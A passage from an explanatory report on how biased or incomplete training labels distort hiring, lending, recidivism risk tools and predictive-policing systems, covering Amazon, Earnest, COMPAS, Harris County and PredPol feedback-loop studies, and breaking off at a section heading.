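Missing information and biased labels can therefore produce the same symptom. Some of Dastin's details suggest that Amazon's models lacked information about ability. The models gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés. They also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. But biased hiring decisions would also affect which words appear in successful résumés, and both problems may have been present. Dastin's story doesn't give the training label or Amazon's hiring rates for equally qualified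 men and women, which would be needed to tell the two problems apart.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state of Massachusetts. One allegation was that Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions", according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the settlement took the place of a lawsuit.

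The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, is more specific than the announcement. It describes a model for refinancing student loans and a later one for new student loans, and the alleged human influence differed between them.

The refinancing model began as a scorecard. Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendations on approval and price, with no written policy on when to do so and no regular record of the overrides. For example, an underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score justified. According to the state, applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes as a result.

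Earnest launched its new student loans in 2019. The state alleged that Earnest designed the model for these loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Only this allegation involves a decision label. If it is correct, the model learned whom Earnest had favoured, whether or not those people were more likely to repay. A newly launched loan has no repayment history, so a lender may be tempted to use past decisions on a similar product instead.

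Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used each college's Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education calculates as the average rate at which loans associated with the college go into default. The state also alleged that using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The document doesn't give the size of the difference.

The Cohort Default Rate is based on real outcomes, but an applicant who has never missed a payment can get a lower score because former students of the same college defaulted. Training on repayment instead of past approvals wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a model trained on repayment will also use the college's rate if it helps to predict repayment.

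Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank in any model, and must test its underwriting models every year for compliance with fair-lending law. It must also keep records of each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how underwriters used it, the decision, any price offered, and the payment history of any resulting loan. An auditor could use those records to compare underwriters' decisions with borrowers' later repayment, but only for the loans Earnest made.

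### A model that did better than the screeners it learned from

A model trained on biased decisions can still choose better than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The label was 1 if the applicant had received a job offer and 0 otherwise, so anyone the screeners hadn't interviewed counted as a failure. This is another example of the hybrid label, with passing the interview as the performance measure. In Rambachan and Roth's theory, a model trained on such a label picks up the screeners' bias.

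The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned each of these applicants, with equal odds, to an automatic interview or the usual screening by people. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

Under the usual screening, about half of the 800 would have got an interview. The automatic interviews raised that share by about 30 percentage points, adding candidates whom the model rated highly but the screeners would have rejected. Dividing the extra job offers by the extra interviews gives this group's pass rate, 37%. With roughly 400 candidates assigned to each group by coin toss, that means about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers.

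Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted per day. The model also increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or previous job.

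Lines of code are a crude measure, though the company didn't reward people for them and colleagues reviewed each contribution. Cowgill's March 2020 draft also leaves some of the comparison groups' pass rates blank, so readers can't check the 14% figure.

Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. They sometimes interviewed people they would normally have passed over, perhaps because of a screener's mood or because a different screener got the file. These interviews worked like a small accidental experiment, and the model learned from the results.

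Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview, one conventional and one unconventional. Conventional candidates pass 20% of interviews and unconventional ones pass 60%, but the recruiter prefers conventional candidates and picks the unconventional one only a fraction q of the time. Anyone not interviewed is counted as a failure. A model trained on these outcomes learns a success rate of 0.6q for unconventional candidates and 0.2(1 − q) for conventional ones, and always picks the type with the higher learned rate.

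| Recruiter picks the unconventional candidate | Learned rate, unconventional | Learned rate, conventional | Pass rate of recruiter's picks | Pass rate of model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |

If q is below 25%, replacing the recruiter with the model makes hiring worse, because the model never picks the better type of candidate, while the recruiter sometimes does by chance. If q is above 25%, the model improves hiring by always picking the better type. This threshold depends on how much better the overlooked candidates are. If they passed only 30% of interviews, the recruiter would have to pick them more than 40% of the time for the model to improve hiring.

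Even above the tipping point, the model underestimates the unconventional candidates' chances of success. In the last row, it estimates that they are about 1.3 times as likely to succeed, when the true ratio is three. Accuracy on past data is also a poor guide. Cowgill proves that a model fits the historical records very well when recruiters are biased and perfectly consistent, but such a model only copies the recruiters' decisions.

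This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's finding that a model trained on the hybrid label gets worse for a group as recruiters become more biased against that group. Cowgill instead compares the model with the recruiters. A model can inherit some of their bias and still improve on the recruiters, as in the last row of the table.

Rambachan and Roth's theory treats what recruiters know beyond the applicant's file as useful information about the applicant, whereas Cowgill's treats it as random noise. The evidence from this company favours Cowgill's theory. Screeners' ratings of the candidates the model had picked helped predict who would pass the interview, but they added no predictive power once Cowgill accounted for the model's score.

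The experiment provides stronger evidence that the model chose well than that screeners' inconsistency caused the improvement. Cowgill says the strongest effects came from candidates whom screeners rarely chose but judged inconsistently. However, the part of the draft reserved for results on such noise is empty.

The experiment also couldn't show how many good applicants both the model and the screeners had rejected, because nobody interviewed them. An employer could find out by interviewing some applicants whose prospects are uncertain. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), another field experiment, instead tracked applicants in the labour market and found that an AI assessment of interviews predicted their later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. Such tracking can supply outcomes for people the original employer rejected. But if success means getting a job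 elsewhere, the label is another employer's hiring decision.

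## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Courts, probation services and prisons use risk assessment tools to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend. Nobody has a complete record of who reoffends, so developers usually train and test these tools on whether police arrest the person again, often within two years. If we ignore wrongful arrests, this label has the same form as the one for untested patients, Y = D·Y*, where Y* is now 1 if the person reoffends and D is 1 if an arrest follows.

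### From offence to arrest

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the path from offence to arrest as a funnel. Police must first learn of the offence, either from a victim or witness or by discovering it themselves, as with drug possession or drunk driving. They do not record every reported incident as a crime. If officers identify a suspect, they may make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record.

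Both reporting and arrest rates vary widely by offence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025) uses a national survey of crime victims to estimate the share of violent incidents reported to police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of incidents known to police in 16 states that led to an arrest. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough chance that an offence ends in an arrest.

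| Offence | Reported to police | Arrest, if police know of it | Arrest, out of all offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | 18% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | 24% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because the two sources cover different years and places and define sexual offences differently. Still, the differences between offences are large enough to matter for a risk tool. If two people are equally likely to reoffend, and one would commit an aggravated assault and the other a rape, the first is several times as likely to be rearrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues warn that tools trained on rearrest may therefore underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

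### Two groups with the same rate of reoffending

The chance of arrest can also differ between groups. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 20% of each group reoffend. Police arrest 30% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The records then show 60 rearrests in the first group and 120 in the second, or 6% and 12% of those released.

A model is calibrated on rearrest if, among people it gives a 12% risk, about 12% are arrested again. A calibrated model that can tell the groups apart will give the second group twice the risk of the first, although both reoffend equally often. Testing the model on held-out arrest records will not reveal this error. Arrest records can also hide a real difference between the groups. If only 10% of the second group reoffended, both groups would have a rearrest rate of 6%, and the model would score them equally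 even though the first group reoffends twice as often.

The example assumes one offence per reoffender. If each reoffender committed five, with the same independent chance of arrest each time, the chance of at least one arrest would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, in the first group and 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, in the second. Rearrest rates would then be about 17% and 20%. The gap in rearrest rates therefore depends on how often people offend as well as how often police catch them.

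Unequal arrest rates also distort the model's inputs, because most tools count prior arrests or convictions. Three past arrests correspond to about ten offences in the first group and five in the second.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about bias in risk tools hardly addressed this problem. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against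 Black defendants.

Northpointe and other critics replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that COMPAS scores roughly did. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants were rearrested. Several researchers then proved that, when groups have different overall rearrest rates, an imperfect tool can't equalise both the share of higher-scoring defendants who are rearrested and the error rates. In ProPublica's data, the overall rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

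Northpointe and ProPublica both treated rearrest as the true outcome. Northpointe's guide describes the COMPAS score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense", and ProPublica measured that by new arrests. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found a processing error that had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the disputed error rates. Researchers still use rearrest as the label on the same data, including in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which calls it a debatable proxy.

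In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how each side's case would change if the records had omitted some reoffenders. For simplicity, they assumed that the records included every Black reoffender and omitted only White ones.

In ProPublica's table, 966 of 2,454 White defendants were rearrested. Suppose another 295 reoffended without being arrested, which would make the White reoffending rate equal to the Black rate. If COMPAS had scored these 295 like the White defendants who were not rearrested, the share of White reoffenders with a low score would rise from 48% to about 54%, further from the Black figure of 28%. If it had scored them like the White defendants who were rearrested, that share would stay at 48%, but the share of White non-reoffenders with a higher score would fall from 23% to about 16%, further from the Black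 figure of 45%.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova prove that counting White reoffenders missing from arrest records couldn't narrow both gaps in COMPAS's error rates at once. This undermines the common defence that the error rates differ simply because Black and White defendants reoffend at different rates, since they would still have differed if the two groups had reoffended equally.

Northpointe's defence is fragile too. COMPAS passed a statistical test of calibration by race, but in the worst case it would have failed if 20 White defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended undetected. When the researchers limited how many of these defendants could share a score, COMPAS would have failed with 30.

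A tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. This apparent bias would disappear if about 7% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, provided that those who escaped had the right mix of risk scores. A developer who used arrest records to "correct" the tool might therefore introduce a bias.

### Arrests for violent offences

Police have less discretion over violent offences than over minor ones, so researchers have often used violent rearrests as a fairer test of risk tools. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined whether Black and White offenders are equally likely to be arrested for these offences. They used incidents that police agencies in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, keeping those with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three-quarters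 of them simple assaults, the least serious type.

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, though the gaps for murder and rape were small.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

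Much of the difference comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89% of the offenders in Memphis and 57% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

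Arrest rates were generally higher for White offenders even within individual police agencies, so location didn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also fitted regressions that accounted for features of the incident, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. In these regressions, the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for White offenders. The difference was close to zero for both kinds of assault and not statistically significant for rape and murder.

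The researchers showed that these estimates are unreliable. The estimated effect of the offender's race changed depending on which cases were included, and it appeared to reverse for simple assaults and rapes with Black victims. A single number would therefore not describe the effect of race on arrest in these data well.

The data can't establish why agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into offences with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are. The data also leave out offences that police never heard about, and mostly count Hispanic people as White.

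The Tennessee figures resemble the two-group example. If 20% of people released in each city committed a simple assault that police knew about, about 5% would be rearrested in Memphis and 11% in Nashville. A tool trained on those arrests would underestimate risk in Memphis, where most of the offenders are Black. A developer who assumed that arrests always exaggerate Black offending, and so lowered Black defendants' scores, would make the error worse.

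Drug arrests, however, do not seem to reflect who commits drug offences. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Officers usually have to discover these offences themselves, so arrest records depend heavily on where they patrol.

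Even for violent offences, the direction of label bias can depend on how the groups are compared. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier study of Black and White people who had offended together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. That study compared people within the same incident, while the statewide figures include differences between cities. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the bias for the offences and places that a tool covers.

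### Adding unrecorded offences in Harris County

A common way to check a tool for racial bias is to compare its predictions for people with the same arrest record. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that many tools have been declared objective because they give the same prediction for people of the same age, gender and arrest record. In the two-group example, this test would match someone with ten past offences to someone with five.

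Zilka and colleagues tried to match people on offences instead, using court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. They scored 10,000 people with four risk tools whose formulas are public. They first matched Black and White people by age, sex and arrest record, and found small differences in scores.

Next, they estimated how many offences were missing from the records. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey in which people report their own offences and arrests. For violent and property offences, they used the national survey of victims. Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives an estimate of its offences. For example, 600 arrests at an arrest rate of 30% imply 2,000 offences, of which 1,400 led to no arrest.

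The researchers distributed the missing offences at random among people of the same age group, sex and race, giving more to those with past arrests for the same kind of offence. They then matched people again on this partly simulated record. This changed which people were compared, but not the tools' scores.

| Tool and what it predicts | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offences |
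|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale, reconviction | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, pretrial risk | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's score range, and positive numbers mean higher scores for Black people. The gaps grew because the surveys implied that White offenders had lower arrest rates for several kinds of offence. A White person therefore tended to have fewer arrests, and so a lower score, than a Black person with the same estimated number of offences.

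Scores for Hispanic people did not show a similar increase and stayed within one percentage point of those for non-Hispanic White people. But the victim survey had too little data on Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used White arrest rates for them for violent and property offences, and the method therefore had little chance of finding a bias in those offences.

The results for Black people are more stable. The gaps persisted when the researchers varied how strongly past arrests affected the allocation of unrecorded offences, and what share of those offences they assigned to people with an arrest record. The figures in the table are based on a share of 100%. When the researchers estimated the share from data, the gaps were generally slightly smaller.

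The main weakness is that national arrest rates may not apply to Harris County. The researchers tested the effect of true arrest rates for Black people being two, three or five times as high as the estimates, but not of their being lower. Arrest rates as low as those in Memphis would shrink the gap for violent offences and might reverse it. The study provides good evidence that matching on arrests can hide a bias, but weaker evidence about its size in this county.

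### When lower accuracy might be an improvement

A model that is worse at predicting arrests can be better at predicting crime, as in the earlier simulation with neighbourhood data. In the two-group example, giving everyone a risk of 9% would fit the arrest records worse than giving one group 6% and the other 12%, but it would correctly treat the groups as equally likely to reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses this argument to challenge the idea that making risk tools fairer puts the public at greater risk.

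The argument is sound in principle, but the article's experiment doesn't test it. Although the article discusses models trained on rearrest, its appendix shows that the main target was COMPAS's own score, in a dataset of 60,789 rows, so the model was learning to predict another model's output. Rearrest appeared only in a separate follow-up dataset of 6,216 records, and neither dataset measured actual offending.

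Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that their model amplified the racial gap in its training data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high risk in the original scores, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers attribute this increase to the biased label. However, turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can widen a gap even when the labels are correct. If 60% of one group and 30% of another are high risk, and a model's only input is group membership, it will be most accurate if it classes everyone in the first group as high risk and nobody in the second.

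They also estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, other things being equal. The article says this comparison accounts for criminal history, but the appendix doesn't list it among the variables. Some of the estimated effect could therefore reflect differences in past arrests.

To make the model fairer, the researchers required it to class Black people and others as high risk at nearly the same rate. Measured against rearrests, its accuracy fell from 73% to 59% for Black people and from 76% to 72% for others, according to the counts in the appendix. By the same counts, the adjusted model put about 98% of both groups in one class. This class appears to be "low risk", although the article defines false positives inconsistently. Because the model equalised the groups by giving almost everyone the same answer, it is of little use to a judge deciding whom to release.

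Some of the lost accuracy may reflect bias in the arrest records, and some may be a real loss in the ability to predict offending. Separating the two would require estimating how often each group's offences lead to arrest, for the kinds of offence that concern the judge.

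## Patrol predictions that shape their own training data

In some cities, software has helped to decide where police patrol, so its forecasts could influence the very records it would learn from next.

The best-known system is PredPol, from an American company of the same name. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and forecasts the crime rate in each from past incidents there. Officers get a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts and patrol them between calls. They record some of the offences they come across, and any of those records that go into the database raise the next forecast for the same boxes.

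PredPol's published formula for the crime rate in a box is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the box's background rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω, as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. The formula has no term for patrol time. An incident counts the same whether officers spent five minutes in the box or five hours.

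The strength of the loop depends on how incidents reach the database. Ensign and colleagues separate discovered incidents, which are recorded only if an officer on patrol finds them, from reported incidents, which residents phone in.

### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

In a simulation for *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Nobody sent officers out based on the forecasts, and the news organisation The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no predictions made by PredPol itself.

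Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a national health survey estimates drug use independently of police records. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated rates of use were fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

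Lum and Isaac then recorded which places the algorithm would have flagged on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac describe such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime". At this stage, the algorithm was only reproducing the pattern in the old records, with no feedback loop.

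To simulate a feedback loop, they assumed that targeted policing would increase the crimes observed in a place by 20%, and they fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts for targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. This shows what would happen if patrols found extra crime at the assumed rate.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and trains on crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, that the Oakland data included drug incidents that hadn't led to an arrest. Lum added that any data with uneven coverage would bias the forecasts, whether police or residents caused the unevenness. This reply works well for the starting records but less well for the feedback loop, which depends on patrolling officers adding records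 of their own. Officers do this less for burglaries, which victims usually report, than for drug offences.

### Why the patrol split runs away

Ensign and colleagues' proof uses an urn model from probability theory, with one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each past incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded incidents and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

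Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery is in A, A's chance of the next patrol rises from a half to two-thirds, which makes the next discovery more likely to be there. Each new ball changes the split less as the urn fills, so the split eventually settles, but it does not tend towards 50%. The long-run share for A is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

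When the urn starts with many records, the final split of patrols stays close to the initial split of records. The two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents in the data had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates had been equal and the urn had kept every record, the first area would have received about 62% of patrols indefinitely.

Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. The officer should spend 52.4% of days in B. If patrols start evenly split, the first 1,000 days yield about 50 discoveries in A and 55 in B, so B's share of patrols rises. It keeps rising, and in the long run B gets every patrol, because B's share of new discoveries always exceeds its share of patrols. Even when B gets 90% of patrols, the next 1,000 days yield about 99 discoveries in B and 10 in A, which gives B about 91% of new discoveries.

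The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, though. If each area started with 100 records, B would have twice as many as A only after officers had logged about 300,000 incidents, based on average growth rates. A bigger difference in crime rates speeds this up. Forgetting old records does too, because each new record then makes up more of the total.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn with Oakland's figures, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used estimated drug use as the true crime rate, which was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second. The first area's correct share of patrols was therefore 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, but in the simulation its share converged to 100%.

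The urn model applies to any system that collects outcome data only where it acts, so a language model trained on clicks on its own answers could form a similar feedback loop.

### How much residents' reports help

Residents can report crimes in both areas, wherever the officer is. Let w be the weight that the system gives to discovered incidents, with 1 − w for reported ones, and let s be A's share of patrols. The average number of new records per day, after weighting, is

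λ_A(ws + 1 − w) for A, and λ_B(w(1 − s) + 1 − w) for B.

The split settles when A's share of new records equals s. If the system uses only reports (w = 0), s settles at the correct share. If it uses only discoveries (w = 1) and the crime rates differ, s can settle only at 0% or 100%.

With equal weights, the Oakland rates give the first area about 60% of patrols, while the correct share is 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues' simulation also came much closer to the correct share than before, but did not reach it.

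For many crimes, the weight on discoveries should probably be much smaller. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, while police on the scene report about 6%. Setting w to 0.06 gives the first Oakland area 56.9% of patrols, which is almost exactly the right share. So in this model, the loop is a serious problem for drug possession but a small one for burglary.

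Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times on simulated Oakland crime. Each run covered a year, and the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of data. When it used only incidents that police discovered on patrol, the division of patrols between areas varied widely from run to run. It still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reports from residents.

### Filtering out the effect of patrols

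Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the records that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. It keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols, and otherwise discards it.

Suppose A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, and both have the same crime rate r. Officers then discover crimes at a rate of 0.9r in A and 0.1r in B. The filter keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's:

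- A: 0.9r × 0.1 = 0.09r
- B: 0.1r × 0.9 = 0.09r

The two areas now look the same, as they should. In general, if A's share of patrols is s, the filtered rates are s(1 − s)λ_A and s(1 − s)λ_B. The factor s(1 − s) cancels, so the ratio of the records matches the ratio of the crime rates. In the simulations, filtered urns appeared to converge to the correct split, and PredPol's forecasts, though still noisy, fluctuated around it.

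Reported incidents need no filtering because they don't depend on the patrol. But if the system gives them less weight, it must still count them in full for the area the officer didn't visit, to make up for the missing discoveries there.

When patrols are split 90/10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the filter keeps only 18% of discovered incidents. At 99/1, it keeps about 2%. A related method, inverse-propensity weighting, keeps every record but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas. Neither method can recover anything about an area where officers never go, unless residents report crimes there.

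The correction also assumes that, once officers are in an area, they discover crimes in proportion to how many occur. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates, but officers choose to record 60% of the offences they could find in A and only 30% in B. The filter adjusts only for where officers went, so A still has twice as many records as B after filtering, and the system sends two-thirds of patrols to A.

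Another difficulty is that ten officers may not find ten times as much crime as one. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime. Under that rule, nine officers in A would detect 99.8% of crimes and one officer in B would detect 50%. The filter would keep a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, so B would appear to have 4.5 times as much crime as A when the true rates are equal. To avoid this, the filter would have to use the probability that police detect a crime in each area, which is harder to find out than the patrol schedule.

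Ensign and colleagues assume that residents' reports track the true crime rate too, and they acknowledge that their solutions might fail without these assumptions.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Residents' reports can skew a crime forecast even if patrols add nothing to the data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people, the share of that year's crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

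The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted the unreported incidents. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. On each simulated day, the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots. A model trained on all the crimes, reported or not, gave each district about the right number of hot spots.

In Usaquén, where only 13% of victims reported the crime, the model trained on reports predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots on average. In Kennedy, where 28% did, it predicted 126.1%. Usaquén's reporting rate is a little over half the district average, but the model predicted about four-fifths fewer hot spots there than the true number. A modest undercount can have such a large effect because only the top 50 cells count as hot spots, so a somewhat lower forecast may drop a cell from the list. A cell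 in another district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

The obvious remedy, dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong cells. Suppose two cells in a district each have ten crimes and victims report 20% overall, but by chance one cell produces one report and the other three. Dividing by 0.2 gives estimates of five and 15. The district total of 20 is right, but police would favor the second cell even though both have the same amount of crime. A full correction would need a reporting rate for each cell, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

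The errors didn't follow income in any simple way. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones. A developer therefore can't correct the errors by assuming that poorer areas report less crime.

Akpinar and colleagues left patrols' effects out of the simulation, so it contains no feedback. In practice, policing may also change how often people report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) also cites evidence that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. If heavy-handed patrols discourage calls, an area could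 look safer in the data while its crime rate stays the same. This feedback would move patrols away from the area, and the record filter wouldn't correct it, because the filter leaves reports unchanged.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrests from a field experiment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol. PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. Officers didn't know whether the boxes came from the algorithm or the analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

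The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Total arrests in each division were also about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days.

Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analyst's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
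|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. This suggests that the algorithm selected busier places, and that officers made no more arrests there than the amount of crime would explain.

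The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm didn't produce a large, immediate change in who was arrested across a division. It is much weaker evidence about arrests inside the boxes, because there were few of them. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of 17. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest, and they didn't test whether arrests were already biased.

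The trial could not reveal much about feedback either. Each division switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any effect of one day's patrols on the records could carry into later maps of both kinds. The algorithm also didn't train on arrests, so it lacked the feedback route that Lum and Isaac had simulated. Akpinar and colleagues describe the trial's researchers as affiliated with PredPol, though this matters less for a randomised comparison with published counts than it would for a less controlled study.

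If analysts' maps also create feedback loops, comparing them with algorithmic predictions could miss the problem. Semsar and colleagues tested a version of this in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, comparing PredPol with simpler hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes cluster. Both methods created loops. PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, and patrols based on a map of the previous month's crime did so in six. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias generally grew faster. When the systems used data on all types of crime, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, but PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The simulation treated police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so patrols may not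 shift in the same directions in the real city.

### When patrols prevent the crimes they would have recorded

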